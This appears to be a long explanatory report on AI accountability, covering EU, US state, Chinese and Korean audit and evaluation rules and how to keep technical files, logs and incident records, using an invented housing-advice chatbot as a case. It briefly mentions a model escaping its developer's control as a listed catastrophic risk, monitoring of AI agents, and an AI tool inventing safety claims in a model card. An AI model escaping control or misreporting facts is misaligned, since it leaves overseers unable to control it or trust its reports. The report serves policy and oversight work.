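Developers may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act; those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points to Appendix 3.5 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, which commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. The appendix exempts a signatory if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that meets the code's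 conditions. It also exempts a signatory that looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint one. That signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires extensive records but little outside checking. Most providers assess their own conformity and sign a declaration. An outside body must be involved for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, many of which already needed one. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as The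 National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system already on the market when its date arrives is mostly exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

### Compliance audits and model tests in the United States

The American state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) limits it to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions exclude errors such as wrong eviction dates, however many there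 are.

California acted first. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though they are not required to use any. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

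New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law on which companies it covers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with that office, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

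Illinois added an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the most significant departure from the other two laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill after the legislature sent it to him in late June 2026. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit whether it complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes following its own framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years.

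In Illinois, an outside auditor will examine a company's AI safety practices, and StateScoop quotes the governor's office as calling it the first state to require such evaluations. The title of a December post by Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, is also accurate because evaluators there would examine a company's models.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and to release a model only if it scores below 60 on a test the developer has chosen and the head of safety signs off. The new model scores 55. An Illinois auditor can confirm that the test took place, that the score was 55 and that the head of safety signed. The Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the test is any good or whether 60 is too high a limit. An evaluator who tests the model might discover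 that it gives dangerous help in areas the developer's test left out, but could miss that the head of safety had never seen the results, because the evaluator looks only at the model.

SB 315 lists ten topics that a framework must cover but leaves the developer to decide how strict to be on each, so a compliance audit depends heavily on what the developer promised. SB 315 also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. However, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it cannot lower its standards quietly.

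The amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large developers both to undergo a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and to have outsiders evaluate their models for each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Developers would also have to publish a report on their models' risks and update it at least every 180 days. The outside evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models. They would have to state whether they disagreed with anything in the developer's risk report, and they would publish their own report.

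This is not yet law. The Senate passed its version on 24 July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House version contains no AI provisions. A committee from both chambers has been trying to reconcile the two since 30 July. Mendelsohn reported on 6 December that the talks were still stuck and that the bill will lapse if the chambers have not agreed by 5 January 2027. The start date in the Senate version is 1 January, so the negotiators may have to change it even if they keep the evaluations.

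The state fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% fine would be $300 million, while the state maximum would still be $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Gujarat's factories reduced pollution mainly where they faced closure, so fines this small may influence developers less than the publicity from a bad report.

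Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a company is covered, because the developer knows how much computing power it used and others usually have to estimate. To address this problem, the Massachusetts Legislature's text calls for the attorney general to consider definitions that other people can verify.

*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan congressional bill from July 2026 that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits. If a federal law passes, Illinois will let developers follow it in place of SB 315, but only if the federal audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least roughly as demanding.

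### China's fixed pass marks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) specifies how many questions providers should ask a model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654, means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it supports the filing and registration process for services that could influence public opinion, so providers that need to file have a strong reason to follow it.

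The provider first builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and updates it every month. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people grade the model's answers, then repeats the process with software grading them. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also tests refusals, using at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 harmless ones. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

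Training data must also meet minimum standards. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. If more than 5% of a sample from a website or supplier is illegal or harmful, the provider may not use that source. The provider must also keep records of where the data came from and who checked it.

Officials can easily check numbers like these, but the numbers are less exact than they look. If the questions were a random sample of real use, a service with a true rate of 89% would reach 900 out of 1,000 about one time in six. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make them easy. The standard does not require outside evaluation, though outside evaluators may use it as a reference.

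Passing also partly reflects political conformity, because eight of the 31 listed risks are violations of "socialist core values", the first being incitement to subvert state power. Inaccuracy counts as a risk mainly for sensitive services, such as those giving medical or financial information, and only when it is gross, so the tenancy chatbot could repeatedly give wrong deadlines and still pass. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says the standard's stricter measures may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

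### South Korea's law and the ISO certificate

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires less of most companies. Anyone offering generative AI must tell users so and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare, loan screening and recruitment, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing that they did. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle. The Act encourages operators of high-impact AI to seek outside verification but does not require it. The maximum fine is about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

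ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. It calls for an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, documented procedures, internal audits and regular management reviews. An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not issue certificates itself. The certification body examines the organisation's documents and interviews staff, then normally returns each year until the certificate expires after three years.

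A certificate shows that an outside body found such a system in place, within a stated scope, when it visited. It does not show that any model is accurate or safe, because the auditors need not test one. The charity could earn a certificate for a well-run process that still lets a bad guidance page through. A developer's certificate might cover its cloud business and leave out the team that trains the model. A certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act, under which only standards that the EU has formally listed for the purpose give a legal presumption of conformity. Anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope, check the expiry date and find out whether a national accreditation body recognises the certifier.

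### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of mandatory evaluation argue that voluntary promises leave too much to the company's discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote leading developers' safety frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible". Under such wording, a developer that is short of time can skip outside evaluation by deciding that it is not appropriate or feasible. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that an internal team lacks.

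In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. They favour laws like SB 53 because these oblige companies to disclose evidence, which can help lawmakers decide what later laws should require.

The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares AI auditors to accountants, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, to show how much an auditor depends on its reputation. But Enron's audit was compulsory, Enron paid for it, and it failed. The comparison therefore supports mandates only if they also specify who chooses and pays the auditor.

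Critics of regulation say that the evidence is too thin to justify it and that early safeguards could stifle innovation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts mandatory transparency as a starting point but argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees value in outside assessment but concedes that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what they are meant to.

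This objection is strongest against rules that fix the questions and the pass mark, as China's standard does. It is weaker against the Massachusetts provision, which lists the risks but lets evaluators choose their methods, though two evaluators' results might then not be comparable. It barely applies to a compliance audit, which requires only the company's promises and evidence of what it did.

Evaluators are also scarce. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* mentions METR, Transluce and Averi, all small research organisations, as possible auditors. When METR examined the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents in March 2026, it sent one person for three weeks. Under the Massachusetts provision, six large developers would need at least 18 rounds of model evaluation a year, each covering every category of catastrophic risk, and six compliance audits.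 Evaluators might take on more work than they can do well, or companies might turn to firms that know auditing but not AI.

Requiring outside evaluation can help create a supply of evaluators, since few people will set up an evaluation firm without customers. The Massachusetts text would have the attorney general publish qualification standards, explore licensing and, if the legislature provides the money, help fund new evaluators. California passed two laws in 2026 that set up a process for writing standards for evaluators and a register of AI auditors, and Virginia is studying licensing. California's register could reduce the number of auditors at first, because the state will bar anyone not on it from offering AI audits.

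Cost is harder to judge, because nobody has yet carried out an audit under these laws. The revenue threshold exempts small developers from the audit requirement. For larger developers, the fee may matter less than the time engineers spend answering evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could delay other work, and different rules in several states would multiply the time needed. In August, Ryan (2026) reported OpenAI's worries about the Massachusetts proposal in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, OpenAI wrote to the legislators that month asking them to copy Illinois instead. Google also opposes the Massachusetts provision, and Anthropic supports it.

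Every company in that argument has a commercial interest in the outcome. By asking for the Illinois rule, OpenAI has accepted that outsiders will check whether it keeps its promises. The disagreement now is over whether they must test its models three times a year and publish what they find, a requirement OpenAI is resisting.

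## Documenting purpose, data and model before launch

A technical file is a set of documents, kept up to date, that describes a service's purpose, design, data, model, tests and changes. Most of it should exist before launch. If the housing charity waited until after a complaint to write down its reasons for letting the chatbot answer deadline questions, an outsider could not tell whether those had been its reasons when it made the decision.

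The charity has no legal duty to keep such a file for its present chatbot, but the annexes of the EU AI Act contain detailed lists it can borrow. Researchers had proposed similar documents before the Act. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components, stating who collected the data, how and why. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which summarise a model's intended use, test conditions, performance and limits (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *MetaGAI*, 2026). Large developers later began to publish system cards for whole services. All of these were voluntary, but the AI Act now calls for datasheets by name.

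### What goes in the file

The Act's longest list is *Annex IV*, which covers high-risk systems. *Annex XI* sets out what developers of general-purpose models must document for regulators, and *Annex XII* sets out what they must tell companies that build on those models. The table combines these lists and adds some items they leave out.

| Item | Question it lets an outsider answer | Closest EU requirement |
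|---|---|---|
| Intended users and uses, and excluded uses | Was the tenant's question one the chatbot was meant to answer? | Annex IV covers intended purpose, but does not ask for exclusions |
| Main decisions, alternatives, approver and date | Who let the chatbot give deadlines, and what else did they consider? | Annex IV asks for reasons and trade-offs, but not for the approver |
| Data sources and rights | Where did this material come from, and was the charity allowed to use it? | Annexes IV and XI cover origin; the public training summary helps with rights |
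| Filtering and labelling | What did people remove, and who decided what a good answer looked like? | Annexes IV and XI |
| Model name, version and supplier | Is the model that gave the wrong date the one the charity tested? | Annex IV |
| Training and adaptation | Did the charity retrain the model or use it as supplied? | Annexes IV and XI |
| Full text of the instructions | Did an instruction cause or hide the error? | None by name |
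| Filters and handover to people | Should this conversation have gone to an adviser? | Annex IV, under human oversight |
| Tools and connected systems | What could the chatbot look up, and could it take any action? | Annex IV |
| Known limits, by topic and group of users | Did the charity know that the chatbot was worse in Polish? | Annex IV |
| Accepted risks, with reasons and a review date | Did somebody knowingly accept this kind of error? | Annex IV, under risk management |

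The file should contain the exact wording of the chatbot's instructions. A summary such as "the chatbot gives short, friendly answers" would omit the 80-word limit on answers, and that limit might be why the chatbot dropped a warning about exceptions. Annex IV doesn't mention such instructions, perhaps because the Commission proposed the first version in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The annex's requirement to explain how the provider integrated or modified a third-party model probably covers them.

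Annex IV also requires providers to explain why their performance measures suit the system. For the charity, the share of correct dates would be a poor measure on its own. A tenant given a date two weeks too late can lose the right to challenge the notice, whereas a date two weeks too early may only make her hurry needlessly. The file should therefore include separate counts of late and early errors.

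The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider of a high-risk system to finish its technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV also requires the documentation to cover cybersecurity, the standards the provider applied and a plan for monitoring the system after launch. The people responsible for tests must date and sign the reports.

### Three entries from the charity's file

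A file can have an entry under every heading and still be useless to an outsider. These invented entries show the difference.

| Entry | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "The chatbot answers tenants' housing questions. It does not give legal advice." | "For tenants in the county who want information about repairs, rent, deposits and notices. It may explain how a deadline works and give a date. It must not advise anyone with a court hearing in the next 14 days; the filter sends them to an adviser. We will not use it to rank applicants for housing. Approved by the head of advice, 2 February 2026." |
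| Guidance pages | "The chatbot draws on our trusted library, which we review regularly." | "212 pages. We wrote 180, and the council lets us reuse 32 (letter of 9 January 2026, attached). In January an adviser checked 195 against current law. We took out the other 17, including both pages about lodgers, so the chatbot has no source on that subject." |
| Accepted risk | "The chatbot may sometimes make mistakes. Users should check important information." | "In 100 test questions the chatbot gave 2 wrong deadlines, both too late. We expect about 2,000 deadline questions a month, so perhaps 40 wrong dates. We considered sending them all to advisers, who can take 600. The director accepted the risk on 20 February 2026, provided that every date links to its source page. The head of advice disagreed. Review by 20 May, or as soon as a tenant reports a wrong date." |

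The poor version of the purpose entry contradicts the service it describes, because most people would consider a date for challenging an eviction notice legal advice. The good version would prevent the charity from later claiming that the tenant had misused the chatbot by asking for a date.

The good entry on guidance pages shows an evaluator where to look for problems. If a lodger asks about notice, the search will find nothing, but the model may well answer anyway, drawing on its training. An evaluator who had read only the poor version might not think to ask about lodgers.

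The good entry on accepted risk would be uncomfortable to read out in court, because it shows that the director expected dozens of tenants a month to receive a wrong date. A cautious lawyer might advise the charity not to write it down. But the entry also shows that the charity had weighed an alternative and set conditions, and that the head of advice had objected. Without it, anyone who wanted to judge individuals by what they did would have little evidence.

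Even in the good version, the estimate of 40 is too precise. Two errors in 100 questions are compatible with a true error rate between about 0.2% and 7%, which would mean between 5 and 140 wrong dates a month. The director should have seen that range before accepting the risk.

### Checklists from Singapore and the United States

Singapore's AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework built on 11 principles, such as transparency, reproducibility and fairness. It lists steps an organisation should have taken, whereas the EU annexes list what a file must contain. For each step, the organisation answers yes, no or not applicable, and names the evidence.

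Some of AI Verify's checks would improve the charity's file. In one, the organisation gives the model the same input several times and sees whether the answers stay within limits the system's owner set in advance. In another, it records the alternative models it tried and how it chose the final one. Annex IV requires reasons for key design choices but does not specifically require a history of the rejected models. AI Verify also checks for a way for users to report harm, with protection for whistleblowers.

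The weakness of AI Verify's checks is that several require only an internal policy document as evidence. The charity could answer yes to having a policy on communicating with users even if no adviser had read it. The charity would do better to write the file from the EU lists and then use AI Verify's checks to see which entries have evidence behind them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been drafting a standard for documenting AI systems and their data. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026) describes a feedback session NIST held with a group of companies that the non-profit had brought together. NIST would define a common set of fields and let each sector write a "profile" specifying how they apply to it. A profile for housing advice, for example, might require every service to state which country's law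 its guidance covers.

Participants also asked for plain language and filled-in examples, because a company can disclose information in a form that few people understand. The draft was still at an early stage when they met, and Partnership on AI wanted NIST to try it out with companies outside the technology sector. A profile would suit a small charity better than a single long template, but only if somebody in its sector writes it.

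### What regulators, customers and the public receive

The charity writes its own file, but the developer holds most of the facts about the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet their duties under Annexes XI and XII. Each field has tick boxes that show whether the information is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning companies that build services on the model. The public gets a separate summary of the training data.

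| Information about the model | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (weights) | To two significant figures | A range | A range | No duty |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No duty |
| Training steps and the reasons for them | Yes | Yes | No | No duty |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No duty |
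| Types of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No | In part |
| How the developer cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No | No duty |

Customers should receive their part of the documentation without asking, but the AI Office has to request what it wants. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the Office strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. No official is obliged to read the form, so a developer could fill it in badly and hear nothing about it for years.

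Developers who sign the code must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, and Article 18 of the Act sets the same period for the file of a high-risk system. Because the period runs from launch, the records of a model still in use after nine years would have to be kept for only one more year. The charity could instead keep each version of its file for as long as a tenant who used that version could still bring a claim.

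The public summary follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets a minimum that developers may exceed. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers must publish the summary on their website and on every public channel where they distribute the model by the time it goes on sale in the EU. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, they must list the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the website domains they scraped (5% for small and medium-sized firms), ranked by the amount of data collected. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must also name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and state when these ran.

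The summary's main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, including copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. In slides presented while preparing the template, the AI Office (2025) said the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. The summary contains no error rates and was not meant to help a tenant decide whether to trust an answer.

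### What the charity must ask its supplier

The customer's copy of the form would give the charity the model's name, release date, size range, permitted uses and broad types of training data. It would not show how often the model gets things wrong, because even the regulators' copy has no field for test results or known faults. Developers of models with systemic risk document their evaluations for regulators separately.

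The charity can still rely on the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, which requires the developer to explain what the model can and cannot do. Under the code, a customer can request further information it needs to understand this, and the developer must reply within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. The developer can withhold trade secrets. If the charity used an open-source model, nobody might be obliged to answer, because the Act exempts most such models.

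The contract should require the developer to disclose model updates and any instructions it adds that the charity cannot see, because the form does not commit the developer to giving notice of changes. The charity also does not know whether the developer will train future models on tenants' conversations, which may include details of debts or domestic violence. The form records whether the developer used any user data in training, but not whether it will use this charity's data.

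The age of the training data also matters. If the law on notice periods changed last spring and the developer collected its data the year before, the model may give the old period whenever the search fails to return the charity's updated page. The public summary should give the collection dates for scraped data, but the charity may have to ask whether later training added newer data.

Narrow questions are harder to avoid answering. If the charity asks for "the model's limitations", it will probably receive a paragraph saying that language models can make mistakes. It could instead ask which version the developer tested and what share of questions about legal deadlines that version got wrong in English and in Polish. If the developer replies that it has never tested this, the reply is still worth filing, because it shows that the charity knew before launch that nobody had tested deadlines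 and that it would have to do so itself. A refusal to answer is also worth filing, so that a court or regulator can later see what the developer withheld.

### How complete published documentation is

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the public summaries of training data. Its first count after fines became possible, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reported that researchers often found summaries only by accident, on pages separate from the rest of the model's documentation. No developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly calls for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included. Some of the wording committed the developer to nothing. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it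 "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

By early December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from small developers or public projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but did not have one. It called this analysis preliminary, and a developer may believe that one summary covers several related models.

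The number of summaries has roughly doubled since August. The lab could then find only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs. The prospect of fines may have encouraged companies to publish, but they have also released more models since then. The summaries have not improved, since most of the new grades are still Cs and Ds.

For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) read 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test measures and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 65% mentioned safety tests, often in a sentence or two. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 32,111 cards in which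 sections on evaluation and limits were also often missing or incomplete.

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automatic scorer that searches the web for a developer's statements on each topic. Three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while smaller ones mostly scored between 40% and 65%. Across the models, documentation on hallucinations (confident false statements, such as the chatbot's wrong date) lost 124 of a possible 200 points. The scorer checks whether a developer has published information, not whether that information is true, and the paper does not compare the scores with those of human readers.

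Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses information from developers, gives less favourable results. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies by then, which may explain part of the fall. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI, among the leaders in *AI Transparency Atlas*, came joint last with 14.

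The two projects reward different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks and only 15% to training data, whereas the Index also covers topics such as computing power and how people use the model after release. A company can publish pages about resistance to misuse and almost nothing about where its data came from. What "80% transparent" means therefore depends on what the scorer counted. For the charity, the overall score matters less than whether the developer has published anything about factual errors.

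### Trade secrets and cost

Developers object that detailed publication would reveal their methods to competitors. Mamirov and colleagues accept that this is a real tension for companies that keep their models closed, since training methods, data sources and design choices can all be commercial advantages. A company that spent a year finding the right mix of training data would gain little from publishing it, while its rivals could use it without repeating the work.

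This is a good argument for limiting who sees a document but a weaker one for not writing it. The tick boxes on the EU form already deal with much of the problem. Regulators get exact figures, customers get ranges, and the training method is withheld from customers and the public. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. A developer that refused to give it to a regulator would need another reason, such as a fear of leaks.

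Protecting trade secrets is also a poor reason for hiding faults. A competitor learns nothing about how to build a better model from being told that this one gets one legal date in 50 wrong. The developer might lose customers by disclosing the fault, but those customers most needed to know about it. The same would apply to the charity's trustees if they hid the 40 wrong dates a month from the people who rely on them.

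Lists of scraped websites are harder to judge because they could both reveal part of a developer's method and invite lawsuits. AIAL found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summaries, and mentions that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. An outsider cannot tell whether a developer omits such a list to protect its method or to avoid a lawsuit. The law requires developers to list the most-scraped domains, which suggests that legislators thought rights holders' interest in knowing outweighed at least some of the harm to developers. The high grades of small developers prove less than they seem to, because a company like Pleias, which trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, risks little by naming its sources.

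The charity's strongest reason for withholding information is safety. If it published the words that make the filter call an adviser, some users would learn how to avoid the filter and others how to jump the queue. It could publish a short system card with the chatbot's purpose and exclusions, its error rate for deadlines and the date an adviser last checked the guidance. The trigger words and the names of junior staff could stay in the internal file, where an evaluator or a court could still see them.

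A separate objection is the work documentation takes. The recommended lengths on the EU form add up to only about 3,000 words, but finding out what to write takes more work than writing it, because engineers, safety staff and communications teams each hold some of the facts and often keep them in different places. Mamirov and colleagues also note that documentation competes with releasing the product quickly. A company that records its decisions as it makes them avoids most of the later search, but it has to interrupt busy people to do so.

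Smaller firms with high-risk systems will be able to use a simplified version of the Annex IV file. The Digital Omnibus extended this right from small and medium-sized businesses to somewhat larger ones, and outside bodies that assess conformity must accept the Commission's simplified form. The charity's longest job would be checking 212 guidance pages against current law, which it should do whether or not it keeps a file.

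### Documentation written by AI

Language models can write some of this documentation. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two tools on 48 popular Hugging Face models. The models' existing cards had at least 1,000 words each, so the tools had better material than they would usually get.

The first tool prompted a Google model to move the text of each card into a standard template without adding anything. The researchers compared the results with the originals by hand. The median card kept 94% of its information, but the worst kept 48%. The tool also invented or misread something in 147 of 1,440 subsections, or about 10%. It did this most often under "intended users" and "ethical considerations", where 15 of the 48 cards contained such errors. In one case it added broad claims about safety practices that the developer had never made.

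The second tool wrote cards from scratch, using each model's files and any research paper about it. Twenty-six of the 48 cards (54%) contained no errors, and the rest had between one and three faulty subsections. Most errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited, such as a wrong dataset size. These figures are less reliable than those for the first tool, because language models marked the cards and nobody checked their verdicts by hand. One of the markers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the cards.

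The second tool also left important sections blank. Of the 48 original cards, 3 had no information about training datasets, compared with 17 of the generated cards. The number of cards without any caveats rose from 3 to 12. The tool was following instructions to write "insufficient information" when the files did not contain an answer, which is better than guessing. But a reader who takes the blank as evidence that the model has no known problems would be misled.

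Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger test, in which ten language models wrote model cards from research papers. The best model wrote fluent, accurate text but left out 21% of the fields required in a complete card. It had also helped to build the reference cards used for marking, which may have raised its score. Giving it more source material made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check.

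The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer factual mistakes, but they still cannot reproduce a reason that nobody wrote down. If the charity used one to complete the entry on accepted risk, it might produce a sensible paragraph about balancing accuracy against access to advice. The director could sign it without having considered the question, and an outsider would find that harder to detect than a blank entry.

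AI is more useful for comparing records. Toma and colleagues found that the research paper for OpenAI's speech model Whisper and the model's configuration file gave different values for a technical setting. The charity could have a language model compare its technical file with the chatbot's live settings every week. If the file describes a filter that sends tenants with a hearing in the next 14 days to an adviser, but the live filter uses seven days, someone at the charity can find out who changed it and why.

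## Keeping logs, change records and incident records while the service runs

If the weekly comparison finds a mismatch in the filter, the charity has to establish when the setting changed and which tenants did not reach an adviser because of it. The technical file describes how the chatbot should work, not what happened in a particular conversation, so the charity also needs logs, and records of changes and incidents to interpret them.

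A good test of these records is whether somebody who was not there could use them, months later, to reconstruct a single harmful answer.

### What a log entry has to contain

The wrong eviction date came in one exchange, meaning one question and its answer. The table shows an invented log entry for it.

| Field | Entry for the tenant's question | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
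| Time | 3 June 2026, 19:42 | Match the answer to the versions in use at that moment |
| Session | Conversation 7F3K, exchange 4 of 6 | Read the question in context without knowing the tenant's name |
| Model version | The developer's identifier for the exact version | Separate a model update from the charity's own changes |
| Instruction version | Version 12 | Look up the exact wording |
| Settings | Degree of randomness; maximum length | Repeat the question under the same conditions |
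| Input | "My notice is dated 1 June. How long have I got to challenge it?" | See whether the tenant left out something important |
| Retrieved documents | Page 87, version 3 | See which text the model received |
| Tool calls | Date calculator: 1 June plus 28 days, result 29 June | Tell a wrong rule from wrong arithmetic |
| Output | "You have until 29 June", with a link to page 87 | Confirm what the tenant read |
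| Filter decisions | Court hearing within 14 days: no | Check whether an adviser should have taken over |
| Human intervention | None | Know whether a person saw or changed the answer |

The log entry gives the version numbers of the instructions and the guidance page instead of their full text. This keeps the entry short, but the charity must keep every version that an entry refers to. If a filter rewrites an answer, the log must include both the model's original answer and the text the tenant saw.

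A model can write part of the filter record. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has its Claude models assess each conversation after replying. The assessment states whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence reason. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the charity would have about 400 false alarms a month among its 40,000 conversations. The method is also designed to detect misuse, so it would probably miss a wrong answer to an honest question.

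The model version is the hardest field to fill in reliably, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. To help detect such changes, the charity could put the same 20 questions to the chatbot every night and record the answers. Some answers will vary even without an update. If each had a 2.8% chance of changing, the lower rate that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured for older models, at least one of the 20 would change on 43% of nights. Three or more would change on about 2% of nights, so at that point it would be reasonable to ask the developer what had happened.

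### Tracing the wrong date to its cause

The tenant tries to challenge her notice on 24 June and learns that the deadline was 15 June. On 6 July she complains to the charity, quoting the reference number the chatbot showed her. Without the number, staff might have to search about 8,000 exchanges from the day she used the chatbot, reading other tenants' conversations as they did so.

The log entry shows that the tenant gave the right date for her notice and that the calculator added 28 days to it correctly. The mistake was the 28-day period, which appears in version 3 of page 87, the version the search tool returned. The page on the charity's website says 14 days. An adviser made that correction on 26 May, the day the law changed, and saved the page as version 4.

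The search tool uses an index, a prepared copy of the website's pages that someone has to rebuild after each edit. The change record for 26 May reads "Text edit, no tests needed", and nobody rebuilt the index.

This is only a likely cause, because the model might have learned the old period in training and not used the page. Staff ask a test copy of the chatbot the same question 20 times with each version of the page. It answers 29 June every time with version 3, and with version 4 it answers 15 June in 19 runs and gives no date in the other. Staff save a copy of the faulty index before rebuilding it, so that an outsider can repeat the test.

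If the log had contained only "page 87", an investigator would have opened the page, found the correct period and probably blamed the model. The charity might then have complained to the developer while its own index kept producing wrong dates.

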